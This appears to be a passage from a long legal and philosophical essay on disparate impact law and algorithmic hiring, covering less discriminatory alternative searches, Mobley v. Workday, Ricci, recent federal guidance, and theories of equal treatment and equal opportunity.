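Both models assess 80% of applicants correctly and send the recruiter the same number of qualified people, so the employer loses nothing by switching to the alternative, which raises the ratio above four-fifths. But some members of group A who would have passed now fail, and they may object that the employer chose the alternative because of its racial effects.

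In *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), Black, Koepke and colleagues argue that companies should have to conduct a reasonable search for less discriminatory alternatives before they deploy a model that creates disparities. Developers already train and compare many candidate models to improve accuracy, so they could compare selection rates at the same time. A rejected applicant usually lacks the data, skills and money to search for an alternative.

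The ordinary reading of Title VII still puts the burden of finding a less discriminatory alternative on the plaintiff, but Black and colleagues argue that the history is less clear. Soon after *Griggs*, some appeals courts made employers show that no acceptable alternative existed. In *Albemarle*, the Supreme Court described the search as the plaintiff's opportunity but did not expressly overrule those courts. Under the 1978 Guidelines, employers were to look for alternatives as part of validating a test. Congress did not settle the question in 1991, but referred to the law as it stood on June 4, 1989, the day before *Wards Cove*. This gives a court some room to hold that a model is not "necessary" if an easy search would have found a better one.

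Even a diligent search may bring only a small improvement. A very accurate model has few mistakes to redistribute, and developers can't know in advance which changes will help most. But Black and colleagues point to Upstart, a company that uses machine learning to assess loan applicants. An independent monitor found alternatives to Upstart's model that performed about as well and had smaller disparities, even though the monitor hadn't explored every stage of development.

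It might seem easy to write a formal definition for courts to apply, such as "at least as accurate, with a smaller gap in selection rates". Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, prove that no definition built only on measured performance can work. Accuracy has to come from the data the employer used in development, because nobody knows how rejected applicants would have performed. The gap can come from the people the model later judged. A plaintiff could then propose this rule:

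- Select exactly those people in the development data who turned out to be good employees.
- Select everyone in the later pool.

As long as no two applicants are identical, this rule has perfect accuracy on the first dataset and no disparity on the second, but it is useless for hiring. A court would reject it, but there is no sharp boundary between this rule and an ordinary model that has memorised its training data. Developers normally detect memorisation by testing a model on data held back from training. In a lawsuit both sides have seen all the data, so Laufer and colleagues conclude that a court must judge whether an alternative could reasonably be expected to work on future applicants. One warning sign is that the alternative is much more complicated than the original, since simpler models tend to generalise better.

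Companies have a different worry, which is that a search may never end. Finding the fairest possible model at a given level of performance is computationally intractable in general, although Laufer and colleagues show that useful improvements are often within reach. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, propose a rule for stopping. The company retrains its model repeatedly with some random variation, discards versions that don't meet its business needs, and keeps the one with the smallest measured gap. After *t* models it may stop if

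E[Uₜ − Uₜ₊₁ | Ûₜ] ≤ c / b

Here Uₜ is the true gap of the best model so far, Ûₜ is its measured gap, *c* is the cost of training one more model, and *b* is how much the company values each unit of reduction in the gap. The left side is the improvement expected from training one more model. If another model costs $500 and the company values each percentage point of reduction at $50,000, it should stop training once the expected improvement falls to 0.01 points.

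The company can't observe that expected improvement directly, so the algorithm calculates an upper limit that holds with high probability. The company can show this limit to a court as evidence that more retraining would probably achieve little. In experiments on credit and housing data, the gain from each new model had shrunk to hundredths of a percent after about 60 models, and in several cases was tiny after fewer than ten.

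The certificate covers only the kind of search the company chose. If all 60 models use postcodes, the result is little evidence about a model without them. The company also chooses *b*, so a company that places almost no value on reducing disparities could stop searching almost immediately. A court would have to decide whether both choices were reasonable, the same kind of judgement that Laufer and colleagues found unavoidable.

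### *Mobley v. Workday*

The leading case on screening software began in February 2023, when Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in a federal court in San Francisco. Because Workday's customers were the employers, Mobley first had to establish that Workday itself could be liable. Judge Rita Lin let the case proceed on the theory that Workday acts as its customers' agent. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) repeats her reasoning that customers allegedly delegate "traditional hiring functions, including rejecting applicants" to Workday's tools. Columbus' BIN 1230 reports that she rejected the claims of intentional discrimination, which leaves the disparate impact claims.

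One of the tools, Candidate Skills Match, extracts skills from a job posting and an application and rates the match from "strong" to "low". Workday told Fortune (2025) that its tools consider only qualifications and are not trained to use or identify race, age or disability. That would be a good answer to a disparate treatment claim, but it is weaker here because the plaintiffs say that ordinary details act as proxies for these traits. Mobley's résumé, for example, lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college. Insurance Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Lin allowed another plaintiff's claim that such software can screen out people with disabilities through signs of illness, such as gaps in employment history.

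The same ruling kept the claims under California's civil rights law. Maatman, Brown and Underwood (2026) explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that these claims may be easier to bring against a software company, because an agent is directly liable under that law for its own part in hiring, whether or not the customer is liable too.

The age claim has gone furthest. In May 2025, Lin provisionally allowed applicants over 40 to pursue it together, because whether the system disadvantages older people has the same answer for all of them. Workday argued that the federal age discrimination statute gives job applicants no disparate impact claim, and HR Dive notes that the federal appeals courts for the Seventh and Eleventh Circuits have agreed. Lin disagreed, and in July 2026 she refused to let Workday appeal immediately, according to Law360's running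 case record, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

The plaintiffs asked in September 2026 to proceed as a class action. Workday opposed this on November 10 and asked Lin to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes its arguments. Workday says the case concerns three features built by two companies and configured by each customer, so there is no single practice to challenge. It says there is no evidence that its AI ever scored most of the people who joined. It also says the plaintiffs' expert offered no opinion on causation and did not analyse age, because the data Workday handed over doesn't include it. Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. No court has yet decided whether the software has a disparate impact.

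One of Workday's arguments is weaker than it sounds, because most job applications fail anyway. Workday points out that the plaintiffs report the same results, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. But the plaintiffs cite testimony that employers received over 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made over 27 million offers, or about one for every 13 applications. At that rate, older applicants could face much worse odds at the 112 employers and still report mostly rejection or silence from both groups. A useful comparison would need selection rates by age, with and without each feature.

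The plaintiffs have struggled to get that kind of evidence. In June 2026 the court ruled that attorney-client privilege protects Workday's bias-testing data. In *Wards Cove*, the U.S. Supreme Court had justified requiring plaintiffs to prove causation by saying that they have broad access to employers' records. That justification is unconvincing when the records lack ages and the test results are privileged, which strengthens the case for making developers conduct the search. The Workday ruling may also encourage companies to test their models through their lawyers, since the results are then less likely to be used against them.

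### Too broad or too weak

Gail Heriot, a law professor at the University of San Diego, thinks the doctrine covers far too much. In her 2020 article, *Title VII Disparate Impact Liability Makes Almost Everything Presumptively Illegal*, she argues that almost any job requirement disadvantages some protected group. A rule about lifting heavy boxes excludes more women than men, and a degree requirement excludes more members of some ethnic groups than of others. She argues that if nearly every employer has a disparity to justify, officials can choose whom to pursue, and cautious employers will protect themselves by quietly hiring according to group numbers. The federal government has since moved towards her position, most recently with the Justice Department's 2026 opinion against the EEOC's guidelines.

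Arithmetic supports part of her argument. If an auditor tests a completely neutral practice for 20 groups, and each test has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰).

Michael Selmi, also a law professor, found that plaintiffs seldom benefit from this apparent breadth. In the court decisions he reviewed for *Was the Disparate Impact Theory a Mistake?* (2006), plaintiffs won about a quarter of their disparate impact claims in trial courts and about a fifth on appeal. Most of their successes involved written tests like those in *Griggs*. Selmi thinks that judges were never comfortable finding discrimination where nobody was at fault, and that civil rights lawyers might have achieved more by persuading courts to define intentional discrimination more broadly.

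Selmi's figures partly answer Heriot, because an employer with a presumptively illegal practice usually wins if the claim reaches a judgment. She could reply that employers pay for lawyers, validation studies and settlements even when they would have won. His figures leave out employers who settled strong claims or abandoned a bad test before anyone sued, so they probably understate the doctrine's influence. The two critics can both be right because they are mostly describing different stages of a case, and a disparity can be easy to find even when liability is hard to establish.

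Screening models make the first of these problems worse. With 50,000 applicants in each group and selection rates near 40%, a gap of only 0.6 percentage points is statistically significant, so almost any widely used model will show a statistically significant disparity for some group. Screening models could reduce the second problem, because a score is a single practice that an expert can rerun and compare with alternatives if the plaintiffs can get access to the model and its data.

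## When correcting unequal outcomes counts as unequal treatment

An employer whose screening model passes 40% of group A and 24% of group B may want to close the gap before anyone sues for disparate impact. But a change that passes more members of group B will usually pass fewer members of group A, and those who lose out can sue for disparate treatment. Title VII prohibits both kinds of discrimination, and Congress never specified which prohibition takes priority when they conflict.

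### The New Haven firefighters

In 2003, 118 firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut, took exams for promotion to lieutenant or captain. The city had paid a consulting firm $100,000 to design them. The firm interviewed serving officers, rode along with them on duty, and drew the written questions from sources the fire chief had approved. The Supreme Court's *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) gives the results:

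| Exam | Group | Candidates | Passed | Pass rate | Ratio to white rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lieutenant | White | 43 | 25 | 58.1% | |
| Lieutenant | Black | 19 | 6 | 31.6% | 0.54 |
| Lieutenant | Hispanic | 15 | 3 | 20.0% | 0.34 |
| Captain | White | 25 | 16 | 64.0% | |
| Captain | Black | 8 | 3 | 37.5% | 0.59 |
| Captain | Hispanic | 8 | 3 | 37.5% | 0.59 |

All four ratios are far below four-fifths. But the groups were small, and the two-proportion test gives a z of only about 1.9 for the gap between Black and white candidates on the lieutenant exam and 1.3 on the captain exam. The order of the scores mattered more than the pass rates, because the city had to fill each vacancy from the top three scorers. All ten candidates in line for the eight lieutenant posts were white. Of the nine in line for the seven captain posts, seven were white and two were Hispanic.

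The city's lawyer advised that a statistical disparity alone was enough to justify a race-conscious remedy. Some firefighters threatened to sue if the city used the test results, and others if it didn't. The city threw the results out. A group of white and Hispanic firefighters who would probably have been promoted then sued. One of them, Frank Ricci, who is dyslexic, had spent more than $1,000 on study materials and paying a neighbour to read them onto tape, and had studied for 8 to 13 hours a day.

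The city replied that it had acted to avoid disparate impact liability, not out of hostility to anyone. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that whatever its motive, the city had rejected the results "solely because the higher scoring candidates were white", which was disparate treatment unless the law excused it.

The Court then had to decide when avoiding disparate impact liability could justify race-based action. The firefighters argued that fear of liability could never be an excuse, or could be one only if the employer really was breaking the law. The Court thought this so strict that employers would hardly dare to correct anything. The city argued that a good-faith belief should be enough, but the Court thought that under such a lax standard employers would discard sound tests at the first sign of a disparity and end up hiring by quota. It borrowed a middle standard from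 its constitutional cases, under which an employer needs a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable before it takes race-based action to avoid a disparate impact.

The pass rates were not enough to provide that basis, because a disparity is only the first thing a disparate impact plaintiff has to prove. The city also needed strong evidence that the exams were unrelated to the job, or that it was refusing an equally valid alternative with a smaller gap. It had no strong evidence of either, and it had never asked for the technical report on the exams that its contract with the firm provided for. Counting the oral exam for 70% of the score instead of 40% would have brought two Black candidates into consideration for lieutenant and one for captain, but nobody had shown that this weighting would identify good officers equally well. The city also suggested grouping similar scores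 into bands, but the Court said that adopting bands after seeing the scores, to help minority candidates, would itself be illegal.

By this standard, an employer could not override its screening model just because the model selects 40% of one group and 24% of another. It would first need evidence such as a validation study showing that the score fails to predict performance, or a tested alternative that works equally well. A rejected applicant would use much of the same evidence against the employer.

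The Court left employers more freedom when they are designing a test. Title VII does not stop them from considering, "before administering a test or practice", how to make it fair to people of every race. The consultants had deliberately oversampled minority firefighters when they studied the jobs, and two-thirds of the oral exam assessors were from minority groups. The majority described these steps as careful efforts to ensure broad participation.

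Justice Scalia joined the majority but wrote separately that its ruling "merely postpones the evil day" when the Court must decide whether disparate impact law is constitutional. He argued that when a test would create an unlawful disparate impact, Title VII requires the employer to change course because of the racial results, and that a decision made for that reason is discriminatory. In his view, since the government may not discriminate by race, it may not order private employers to do so either. He thought the absence of explicit quotas would not save the law, because an employer who designs its hiring to reach a racial target is still discriminating, "just one step up the chain". He saw one possible defence, that disparate impact is a tool for detecting hidden intent, but doubted that this fitted a law under which an employer with innocent motives can still lose.

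### Why New Haven's decision was discriminatory

Whether Scalia's argument succeeds depends partly on what was wrong with the city's decision. Primus, in *The future of disparate impact*, offers three readings of the case:

- **The general reading.** Every remedy for a disparate impact takes account of race and therefore conflicts with equal treatment. Primus attributes this view to Scalia and thinks it would probably be fatal to the doctrine.
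- **The institutional reading.** The wrong body acted. Judges have to notice race in order to remedy discrimination, but public employers are under pressures that make the same discretion dangerous. Justice Alito's concurrence in *Ricci* illustrates the danger with evidence that the mayor's staff wanted to please an influential pastor who opposed the results.
- **The visible-victims reading.** The decision took a chance of promotion away from identifiable people who had earned it. A court would normally order an employer to use a different test in future, and nobody could say who would have won under the old one.

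The general reading would put almost any effort by a developer to narrow a gap at legal risk. The visible-victims reading would allow a developer to retrain a model before anyone applies, but not to rerun it on the same 1,000 applicants until the results look better. Critics can fairly ask why a racial motive should become acceptable when the people it harms are harder to see. Primus concedes that many people will find the distinction unprincipled, but notes that courts already draw it.

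The Supreme Court's 2015 decision in *Inclusive Communities* weakened the general reading by upholding disparate impact claims in housing. Primus (2015) concluded in *Of Visible Race-Consciousness and Institutional Role* that only the other two readings remained viable. Later decisions have made that conclusion less secure.

### *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard*

In June 2023 the US Supreme Court ended race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina, which had both weighed an applicant's race as one factor among many. The Court found that their goals, such as training future leaders, were too vague for a court to measure, that their racial categories were too broad, and that the programmes had no end date. It also reasoned that because places were limited, an advantage for some applicants was a disadvantage for others. Universities may still consider what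 applicants write about how race affected their lives, but they must judge each applicant's individual experience and not race itself.

*Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023) concerned the Constitution and Title VI, a statute on federally funded programmes, so it did not directly change the rules for employers. But its reasoning makes it legally risky for any public body to give a model race as an input. Ho and Xiang (2020) had already warned in *Affirmative Algorithms* that the admissions cases demanded individual consideration and barred fixed numerical weights for race, whatever their purpose. This matters for scoring models because they usually consist of numerical weights.

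The decision was much less clear about neutral rules adopted in the hope of a more diverse result. According to *Affirmative Action After SFFA* (Feingold, 2024), the decision caused considerable confusion about whether universities may still pursue racial diversity, including by race-neutral means.

### The Justice Department's opinion of June 2026

On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which gives legal advice to the executive branch, answered a question from the chair of the EEOC in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*. The Office concluded that the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines are unconstitutional, but that courts can save Title VII's disparate-impact provisions by reading them narrowly.

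The Office of Legal Counsel's main argument extends Scalia's and starts from Heriot's point that nearly every job requirement disadvantages some protected group. Under the 1978 Guidelines, an employer with a disparity must usually defend the requirement with a validation study, and one common type of study has 34 "essential" documentation requirements. It is often easier to adjust how many people are selected from each group. The Office infers that the Guidelines push employers into race-based decisions, which the government may neither make nor encourage. It raises a similar objection to the EEOC's affirmative action guidelines, which allowed employers to set racial "goals and timetables" without first establishing that they had broken the law.

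To avoid this pressure, the Office would treat disparate impact as a way to find practices that probably conceal intentional discrimination. It sets three limits on liability:

1. **Business necessity.** The employer need only show that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. Aptitude tests, background checks and high school diploma requirements are presumptively related to the job.
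2. **Causation.** From the first complaint onwards, the plaintiff must identify a specific practice and show that it caused the disparity, rather than outside factors or the employer's other practices.
3. **Alternatives.** The plaintiff must prove that another practice would reduce the disparity and serve the employer equally well, taking account of cost. If the cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable, the employer wins.

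Under these limits, the employer in the running example could defend its model's use of postcodes by saying that people who live nearby arrive on time, and it might not need data to support this. A rejected applicant who found a model with a smaller gap in outcomes could still lose if retraining was expensive.

The Office cites the Supreme Court's decisions in *Ricci* on the pressure employers face, *Inclusive Communities* on the need to limit liability, and *Students for Fair Admissions* on the rule that racial preferences need a precise justification and an end point. It uses *Ames* to argue that disparate impact law must protect majority and minority groups alike. It takes its method from *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), in which the Court held that section 2 of the Voting Rights Act imposes liability only where the circumstances strongly suggest intentional discrimination. The Office argues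 that Title VII needs the same update.

The concern about pressure is reasonable, since New Haven discarded a job-related exam because of its racial results. But the proposed limits fit existing law poorly. *Griggs* struck down a high school diploma requirement, and the Office now lists such requirements as presumptively lawful. The Office explains *Griggs* as a case with a serious risk of intentional discrimination, although the lower courts had found no such intent. A presumption in the employer's favour also shifts some of the burden that Congress put on employers in 1991 back to plaintiffs. *Callais* is a weaker guide here because it interpreted a different statute.

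Under the opinion's third limit, an employer that refuses an equally good alternative with a smaller disparity gives a court reason to suspect intentional discrimination. Yet the Office also considers it intentional discrimination to adopt a neutral rule in order to change the racial balance. An employer offered an equally good model with a smaller disparity could therefore be at risk if it refuses the model or if it adopts the model to change the racial balance. The employer would be safest if it had another reason to switch, such as lower cost or more accurate predictions.

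The Office's opinion does not address age discrimination, because the Constitution treats distinctions by age less strictly than distinctions by race, so its reasoning does not apply to the age claims against Workday. Under the opinion, plaintiffs may still use statistics as evidence that an employer discriminated on purpose. Reed Smith's *DOJ shifts stance on disparate impact* explains that the opinion has no force in court.

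The Justice Department announced that employers could use tests and background checks without fear of violating Title VII merely because the results differed between groups. Former agency leaders called the opinion a risk to employers, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026). Reed Smith quotes a former lawyer in the department's Civil Rights Division, who replied that courts "have long recognized the lawfulness of disparate impact". The warning is sound, because an employer that stops checking its model when the EEOC stops pursuing disparate impact could still lose a lawsuit by a rejected applicant if the judge follows *Griggs* and the 1991 Act.

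### Neutral rules chosen for their racial effect

New Haven discarded results that people had already earned. A developer who retrains a model typically acts less directly, replacing one neutral rule with another because the new one narrows a gap. On October 19, 2026, the Supreme Court agreed to hear *Association for Education Fairness v. Montgomery County*, which concerns a similar choice.

Montgomery County, Maryland, runs selective programmes at four middle schools. Mark and Orellana Hernandez (2026) write in *Supreme Court to hear case challenging admissions criteria* that a 2016 report found "significant racial and socioeconomic disparities" in the county's academically rigorous programmes. The district began to consider poverty levels at applicants' schools, and the share of Asian American students fell. Balingit (2026) reports in *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school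 admissions* that a group of parents sued in 2020, alleging that the district had designed the policy to admit more Black and Latino students at the expense of Asian Americans. The district later introduced a lottery for students with high test scores, but students at affluent schools, where more Asian Americans are enrolled, need higher scores to enter it. The equivalent in hiring would be a model that ranks each applicant against others from the same neighbourhood.

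The rule never mentions race. The lower courts dismissed the case, reasoning that the policy had not harmed Asian American students as a group because they still won places at a higher rate than the applicant pool as a whole. The parents argue that this comparison is not enough. The Supreme Court will consider whether people who say that a neutral policy targeted their race must also show that it harmed their group disproportionately.

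The answer depends on the baseline. In the earlier example of a less discriminatory alternative, the employer replaced its model with an equally accurate one:

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Group A passed | 200 of 500 (40%) | 176 of 500 (35.2%) |
| Group B passed | 120 of 500 (24%) | 144 of 500 (28.8%) |
| Group A's share of those who passed | 62.5% | 55% |

Group A makes up half the applicants and still receives 55% of the places, so by the lower courts' comparison it has suffered no disproportionate harm. But it receives 24 fewer places than it did under the old model. If the Supreme Court adopts the comparison with the old model, almost any correction that shifts places between groups will show some harm, and the outcome of the dispute will depend on the correction's purpose.

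Under *Feeney*, a court would then ask whether the decision-maker acted because of the harm or in spite of it. A school district could say that it wanted to give poor children a better chance. A developer would have more trouble if its records showed only that it kept retraining the model until group B's selection rate rose.

The case directly concerns only public bodies, but its reasoning could also apply to private employers, because Primus treats the constitutional rule and Title VII's ban on disparate treatment as substantively interchangeable for this purpose. The Court has not yet decided the case, so it is unclear how far a developer may pursue a racial goal through neutral means.

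### What a developer can change

Because proxies for race remain when race itself is hidden from a model, a developer may need to use race to find or correct a disparity. Legal scholars disagree about how the law should treat this. Bent (2020), in *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?*, argues that a fairness constraint that uses race is probably disparate treatment, which the employer must then justify. Kim (2022), in *Race-Aware Algorithms*, argues that a court should first ask whether the particular use of race discriminates against anyone, and that often it won't. An employer that advertises a job more widely to attract Black applicants has considered race, but a white applicant who faces more competition as a result has no legal claim.

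This difference in starting point determines whether a developer must justify correcting for bias. On Kim's view, a developer who removes a source of bias needs no special defence. Bent would defend the correction as voluntary affirmative action under *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979), in which the Supreme Court allowed an employer to reserve half the places in a training programme for Black workers. Black workers held 1.83% of the plant's skilled craft jobs but made up 39% of the local labour force. Under *Weber*, a plan must be temporary and must correct long-standing segregation without unnecessarily harming white workers. Few companies with a new screening model could easily meet those conditions.

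**Adjusting the design before deployment** is the safest approach. Kim argues that if supervisors' ratings mark down Black employees who are as productive as their white colleagues, a developer may drop those ratings from the training data, since no white applicant is entitled to an advantage that comes from biased records. The developer may also collect more data on groups that the records cover poorly, or choose a better outcome to predict. Kim describes a health care algorithm that predicted patients' medical costs as a stand-in for their needs. Black patients tended to consume less care than equally sick white patients, so the algorithm directed extra help to white patients ahead of sicker Black patients. When researchers had it predict chronic conditions instead, it performed about as well and the racial gap shrank substantially.

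*Ricci* supports Kim's argument because the majority expressly allowed employers to consider fairness to every race while designing a test. The Office of Legal Counsel's position gives developers less room if they aim to change the racial balance. Removing a bad measure is still different from aiming for a particular racial balance, and a developer who can show that the old ratings misjudged people's work has a reason to remove them that does not depend on the final selection rates.

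**Choosing among neutral models** is a less certain case of unequal treatment. A developer might train 60 models that never see race, apply the same cut-off to everyone, and keep the model with the smallest gap. Or it might use an automated procedure that removes features correlated with race until the gap is acceptable. Each finished model treats identical applications identically, but race influenced which model the developer kept. Kim considers the law on automated corrections unsettled. A method is more vulnerable to legal challenge the more it simply pursues proportional results, and easier to defend if the developer can explain each change, for example by saying that a feature was unreliable or reflected past discrimination.

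A rejected applicant would also have to prove that the choice of model caused the rejection. Kim argues that this is hard because there was never one correct model to compare with. Random choices in training can change an individual's result, and researchers have found that removing one person from the training data can change someone else's. This argument is persuasive when the developer chooses among 60 untested models. It is weaker when an employer replaces a model that has already scored real applicants, because the old scores show who would have passed.

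**Group-specific cut-offs** are much riskier. If the employer required 70 points from group A and 64 from group B, the employer might equalise selection rates, but an applicant from group A who scored 67 would fail only because of his group. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 prohibits employers from adjusting scores or using different cut-offs on "employment related tests" because of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Bent explains that Congress wanted to end "race-norming", in which employers graded people of different races by different standards. Courts have nevertheless allowed different fitness standards for men and women, such as 30 push-ups for men and 14 for women, reasoning that these standards demand equal effort.

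Kim notes that a score calculated from a résumé may not be a "test" in this sense, because the applicant does not answer questions or perform a task, but she still expects race-based cut-offs to fail because they resemble quotas. Bent argues that voluntary algorithmic affirmative action should survive both *Ricci* and the ban on race-norming. Kim has the better argument on cut-offs, at least as a prediction of what courts will do. Both wrote before *Students for Fair Admissions* and *Ames*, which make racial preferences harder to defend.

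A subtler method applies one cut-off but lets the model weigh other facts differently by race. Housing stability, for example, might predict reoffending less well for minority defendants than for white ones. Deborah Hellman, a law professor, argues in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) that the law does not forbid every use of race inside an algorithm, and sometimes allows a model to use it to determine which other traits are informative. Kim agrees that this need not be disparate treatment, because it does not shift the predictions for everyone in a group in the same direction and may make predictions more accurate for everyone. She thinks courts should examine the designer's decision to include race, rather than simply changing an applicant's race and rerunning the model.

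Precedent makes this position hard to defend. Bent imagines a city where a written exam predicts success well for white firefighters and a practical exam predicts it well for the others. If the city weighted the two exams differently by race, it would violate Title VII even though its predictions improved. In *Manhart*, the Supreme Court likewise held that accuracy did not excuse a rule that depended on sex. A court could distinguish a complex model from these cases, but an applicant who would have been selected if they were of another race has an obvious argument under *Bostock*.

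**Overriding the results afterwards** comes closest to what New Haven did. In *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016), Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst read *Ricci* to mean that an employer already hiring with a model needs a strong basis in evidence before it can correct a disparity. Kim reads the case more narrowly. She argues that it protected firefighters who had studied for months for an exam the city had promised to use, whereas a screening model usually relies on existing records. She thinks an employer may change or abandon a deployed model for future applicants, as long as it does not upset legitimate expectations.

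Kim is more convincing about future applicants, who have no claim to be scored by the old model. But if the employer has already scored the 1,000 applicants and then moves 40 members of group B above the cut-off, the fact that applicants did not study is a weak defence. A member of group A who lost his place can point to the score, the change and the racial reason for it. The employer could avoid much of this risk by testing the model on past applications and correcting it before anyone else applies.

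## The moral arguments for each target

Legal disputes about correcting a gap reflect an older disagreement about why discrimination is wrong. Driver (2024) explains that the segregated schools the Supreme Court ruled against in *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954) both sorted children by race and perpetuated racism by suggesting that Black people were inferior. People who think the sorting was the main wrong tend to favour equal treatment, while those who object mainly to the racial hierarchy have more reason to care about outcomes.

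### The claim to be judged as an individual

Anticlassification is the objection to sorting people by race, whichever group gains. The usual defence of it is that people have a right to be judged as individuals. The Supreme Court has often told governments not to treat citizens "as simply components of a racial, religious, sexual or national class", a phrase that also appears in *Manhart*, the pension case.

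The appeal of equal treatment is easy to see when an employer sets a different cut-off score for each group. An applicant from group A can then fail with a score that would have passed in group B, because of a group membership he did not choose and cannot change.

The Court has said little about what it means to treat someone as an individual. Eidelson (2020), in *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness*, notes that the phrase sometimes just means deciding case by case. A football manager does this when he adjusts training for each player, and so does a city that tests each dog for safety instead of banning whole breeds. This is often sensible, but it has little to do with respect for persons.

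Eidelson argues that the moral complaint is about autonomy, a person's capacity to shape their own life. To respect it, a decision-maker must give reasonable weight to relevant, available evidence of that person's choices. An employer fails to do this if it rejects someone for an old conviction despite obvious evidence of rehabilitation. It also fails if it uses a screening model that lowers a woman's score because women leave the job sooner on average, but takes no account of her ten years with her last employer. In an earlier book, *Discrimination and Disrespect* (2015), Eidelson argues that discrimination is intrinsically wrong when it shows disrespect for someone's personhood, which includes their equal standing as well as their autonomy. On this account, a rejection can wrong an applicant even if they go on to find a better job.

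Eidelson thinks an employer can consider an applicant's race alongside their choices and still respect them. Sometimes the choices are hard to interpret without knowing the applicant's race. He gives the example of a university that treats relationships with faculty mentors as a sign of initiative. Professors respond more readily to white men who approach them, so other students need more initiative to build the same relationships. A committee that ignores this will underestimate those students.

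A critic could reply that such a correction also relies on an average. It gives extra credit to a Black student whose professors were eager to help, and none to a white student whose professors ignored him. Eidelson answers that people should draw inferences humbly and set them aside when they have better evidence about the person. That is reasonable, but it makes his principle harder to apply than a ban on using race. A supporter of the ban can still defend it as a safeguard against officials who would misuse race, though that is a weaker claim than that every racial distinction wrongs someone.

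### The claim that groups should not stay subordinate

The law professor Owen Fiss thought that a focus on individuals missed the main problem. In *Groups and the Equal Protection Clause* (1976), he called the prevailing idea of equality "highly individualistic" and proposed a group-disadvantaging principle instead. *Second Redemption, Third Reconstruction* summarises this principle as a rule against laws that cause "status-harm" to disadvantaged groups, meaning harm to their position in society.

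This principle differs from anticlassification in two ways. It can condemn a neutral rule, such as the diploma requirement in *Griggs*, if the rule helps keep a disadvantaged group subordinate. It is also deliberately one-sided, because a hiring plan that denies some white applicants a job does not make white people a subordinate group. The Supreme Court took a different approach that same year in *Washington v. Davis*, the case about the police recruits' test.

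Lawyers now call this wider concern antisubordination. Balkin and Siegel (2003), in *The American Civil Rights Tradition*, describe it as opposition to practices that keep historically oppressed groups in a lower social position. They argue that it overlaps with anticlassification, because judges' views about subordination have influenced what they count as a classification. For example, courts apply strict scrutiny to race-conscious admissions but not to police descriptions of suspects, which often mention race.

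In *When Is Discrimination Wrong?* (2008), Deborah Hellman argues that distinguishing between people is wrong when it demeans any of them, a view that doesn't fit neatly into either camp. A law that sends Black passengers to the back of the bus demeans them. A state that refuses to license drivers under 16 also treats people differently because of a trait they can't change, but it doesn't demean teenagers.

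Hellman's theory does not require equal outcomes, and a gap between 40% and 24% is not demeaning in itself. But the theory does explain why it might matter which group a distinction favours. Taking points off applications with names common among Black Americans repeats an old message that Black people are inferior, while adding points for group B sends no such message about group A. Some members of group B may still feel that the extra points imply they could not succeed without help, so a developer who adopted this standard would have to decide whose interpretation counts.

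### What makes an opportunity equal

Many people reject both strict blindness to groups and equal results, and say they want equal opportunity instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Equality of Opportunity* arranges versions of this idea from formal to substantive. Formal equality of opportunity requires that positions be open to everyone, without legal barriers or direct discrimination. A meritocratic version adds that the best-qualified applicant should get the position. Substantive versions also require that people have a fair chance to become qualified.

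The philosopher Bernard Williams illustrated the difference with a society that recruits its prestigious warriors only from rich families. Reformers open the competition to everyone and select the strongest candidates. The rich still win every place, because everyone else is too undernourished to have a realistic chance.

The political philosopher John Rawls wanted to rule out this kind of result. His principle of fair equality of opportunity requires that people with the same talent, ability and willingness to use them have "the same prospects of success regardless of their social class of origin". The principle concerns how a society arranges its institutions, such as schools, so it gives an individual employer only limited guidance. Rawls's version covers class but not race or sex, although some philosophers would extend it.

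The economist John Roemer turned a similar idea into a method of calculation. *Equality of Opportunity* (Roemer and Trannoy, 2013) divides what affects a person's success into circumstances, which the person can't control, and effort. People who share the same circumstances form a type. The method measures effort by a person's rank within their type. Someone from a poor family who studied longer than 80% of their type therefore counts as having tried as hard as someone from a rich family who studied longer than 80% of theirs, even if the person from the rich family studied for more years.

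This is controversial, because it excuses part of a person's own behaviour. The philosopher G. A. Cohen considered someone who grows up poor, struggles in an underfunded school and comes to dislike education. Cohen would not hold this person responsible for the low wage that follows, but Ronald Dworkin presumably would, because he thought people should answer for preferences they identify with.

Roemer's method then selects the policy φ that maximises

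∫₀¹ minₜ vᵗ(π, φ) dπ

Here *t* is a type, π is a person's rank within it (from 0 to 1), and vᵗ(π, φ) is the result, such as a wage, that a person at that rank gets under policy φ. The formula takes the worst-off type's result at each rank and adds these results together. Because the aim is to raise the lowest results rather than to make results equal, it avoids the levelling-down objection, that a policy could achieve equality by making some people worse off and nobody better off.

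### If the lower scores come from worse schooling

Suppose that the screening model's score predicts job performance well, and that its 1,000 applicants went to either strong or weak schools:

| Schools | Group A applicants | Group B applicants | Share who pass, in both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 400 | 200 | 48% |
| Weak | 100 | 300 | 8% |

The model passes 200 members of group A (192 + 8) and 120 of group B (96 + 24), as in the original example. Schooling accounts for the whole gap, because applicants from the same kind of school pass at the same rate in both groups.

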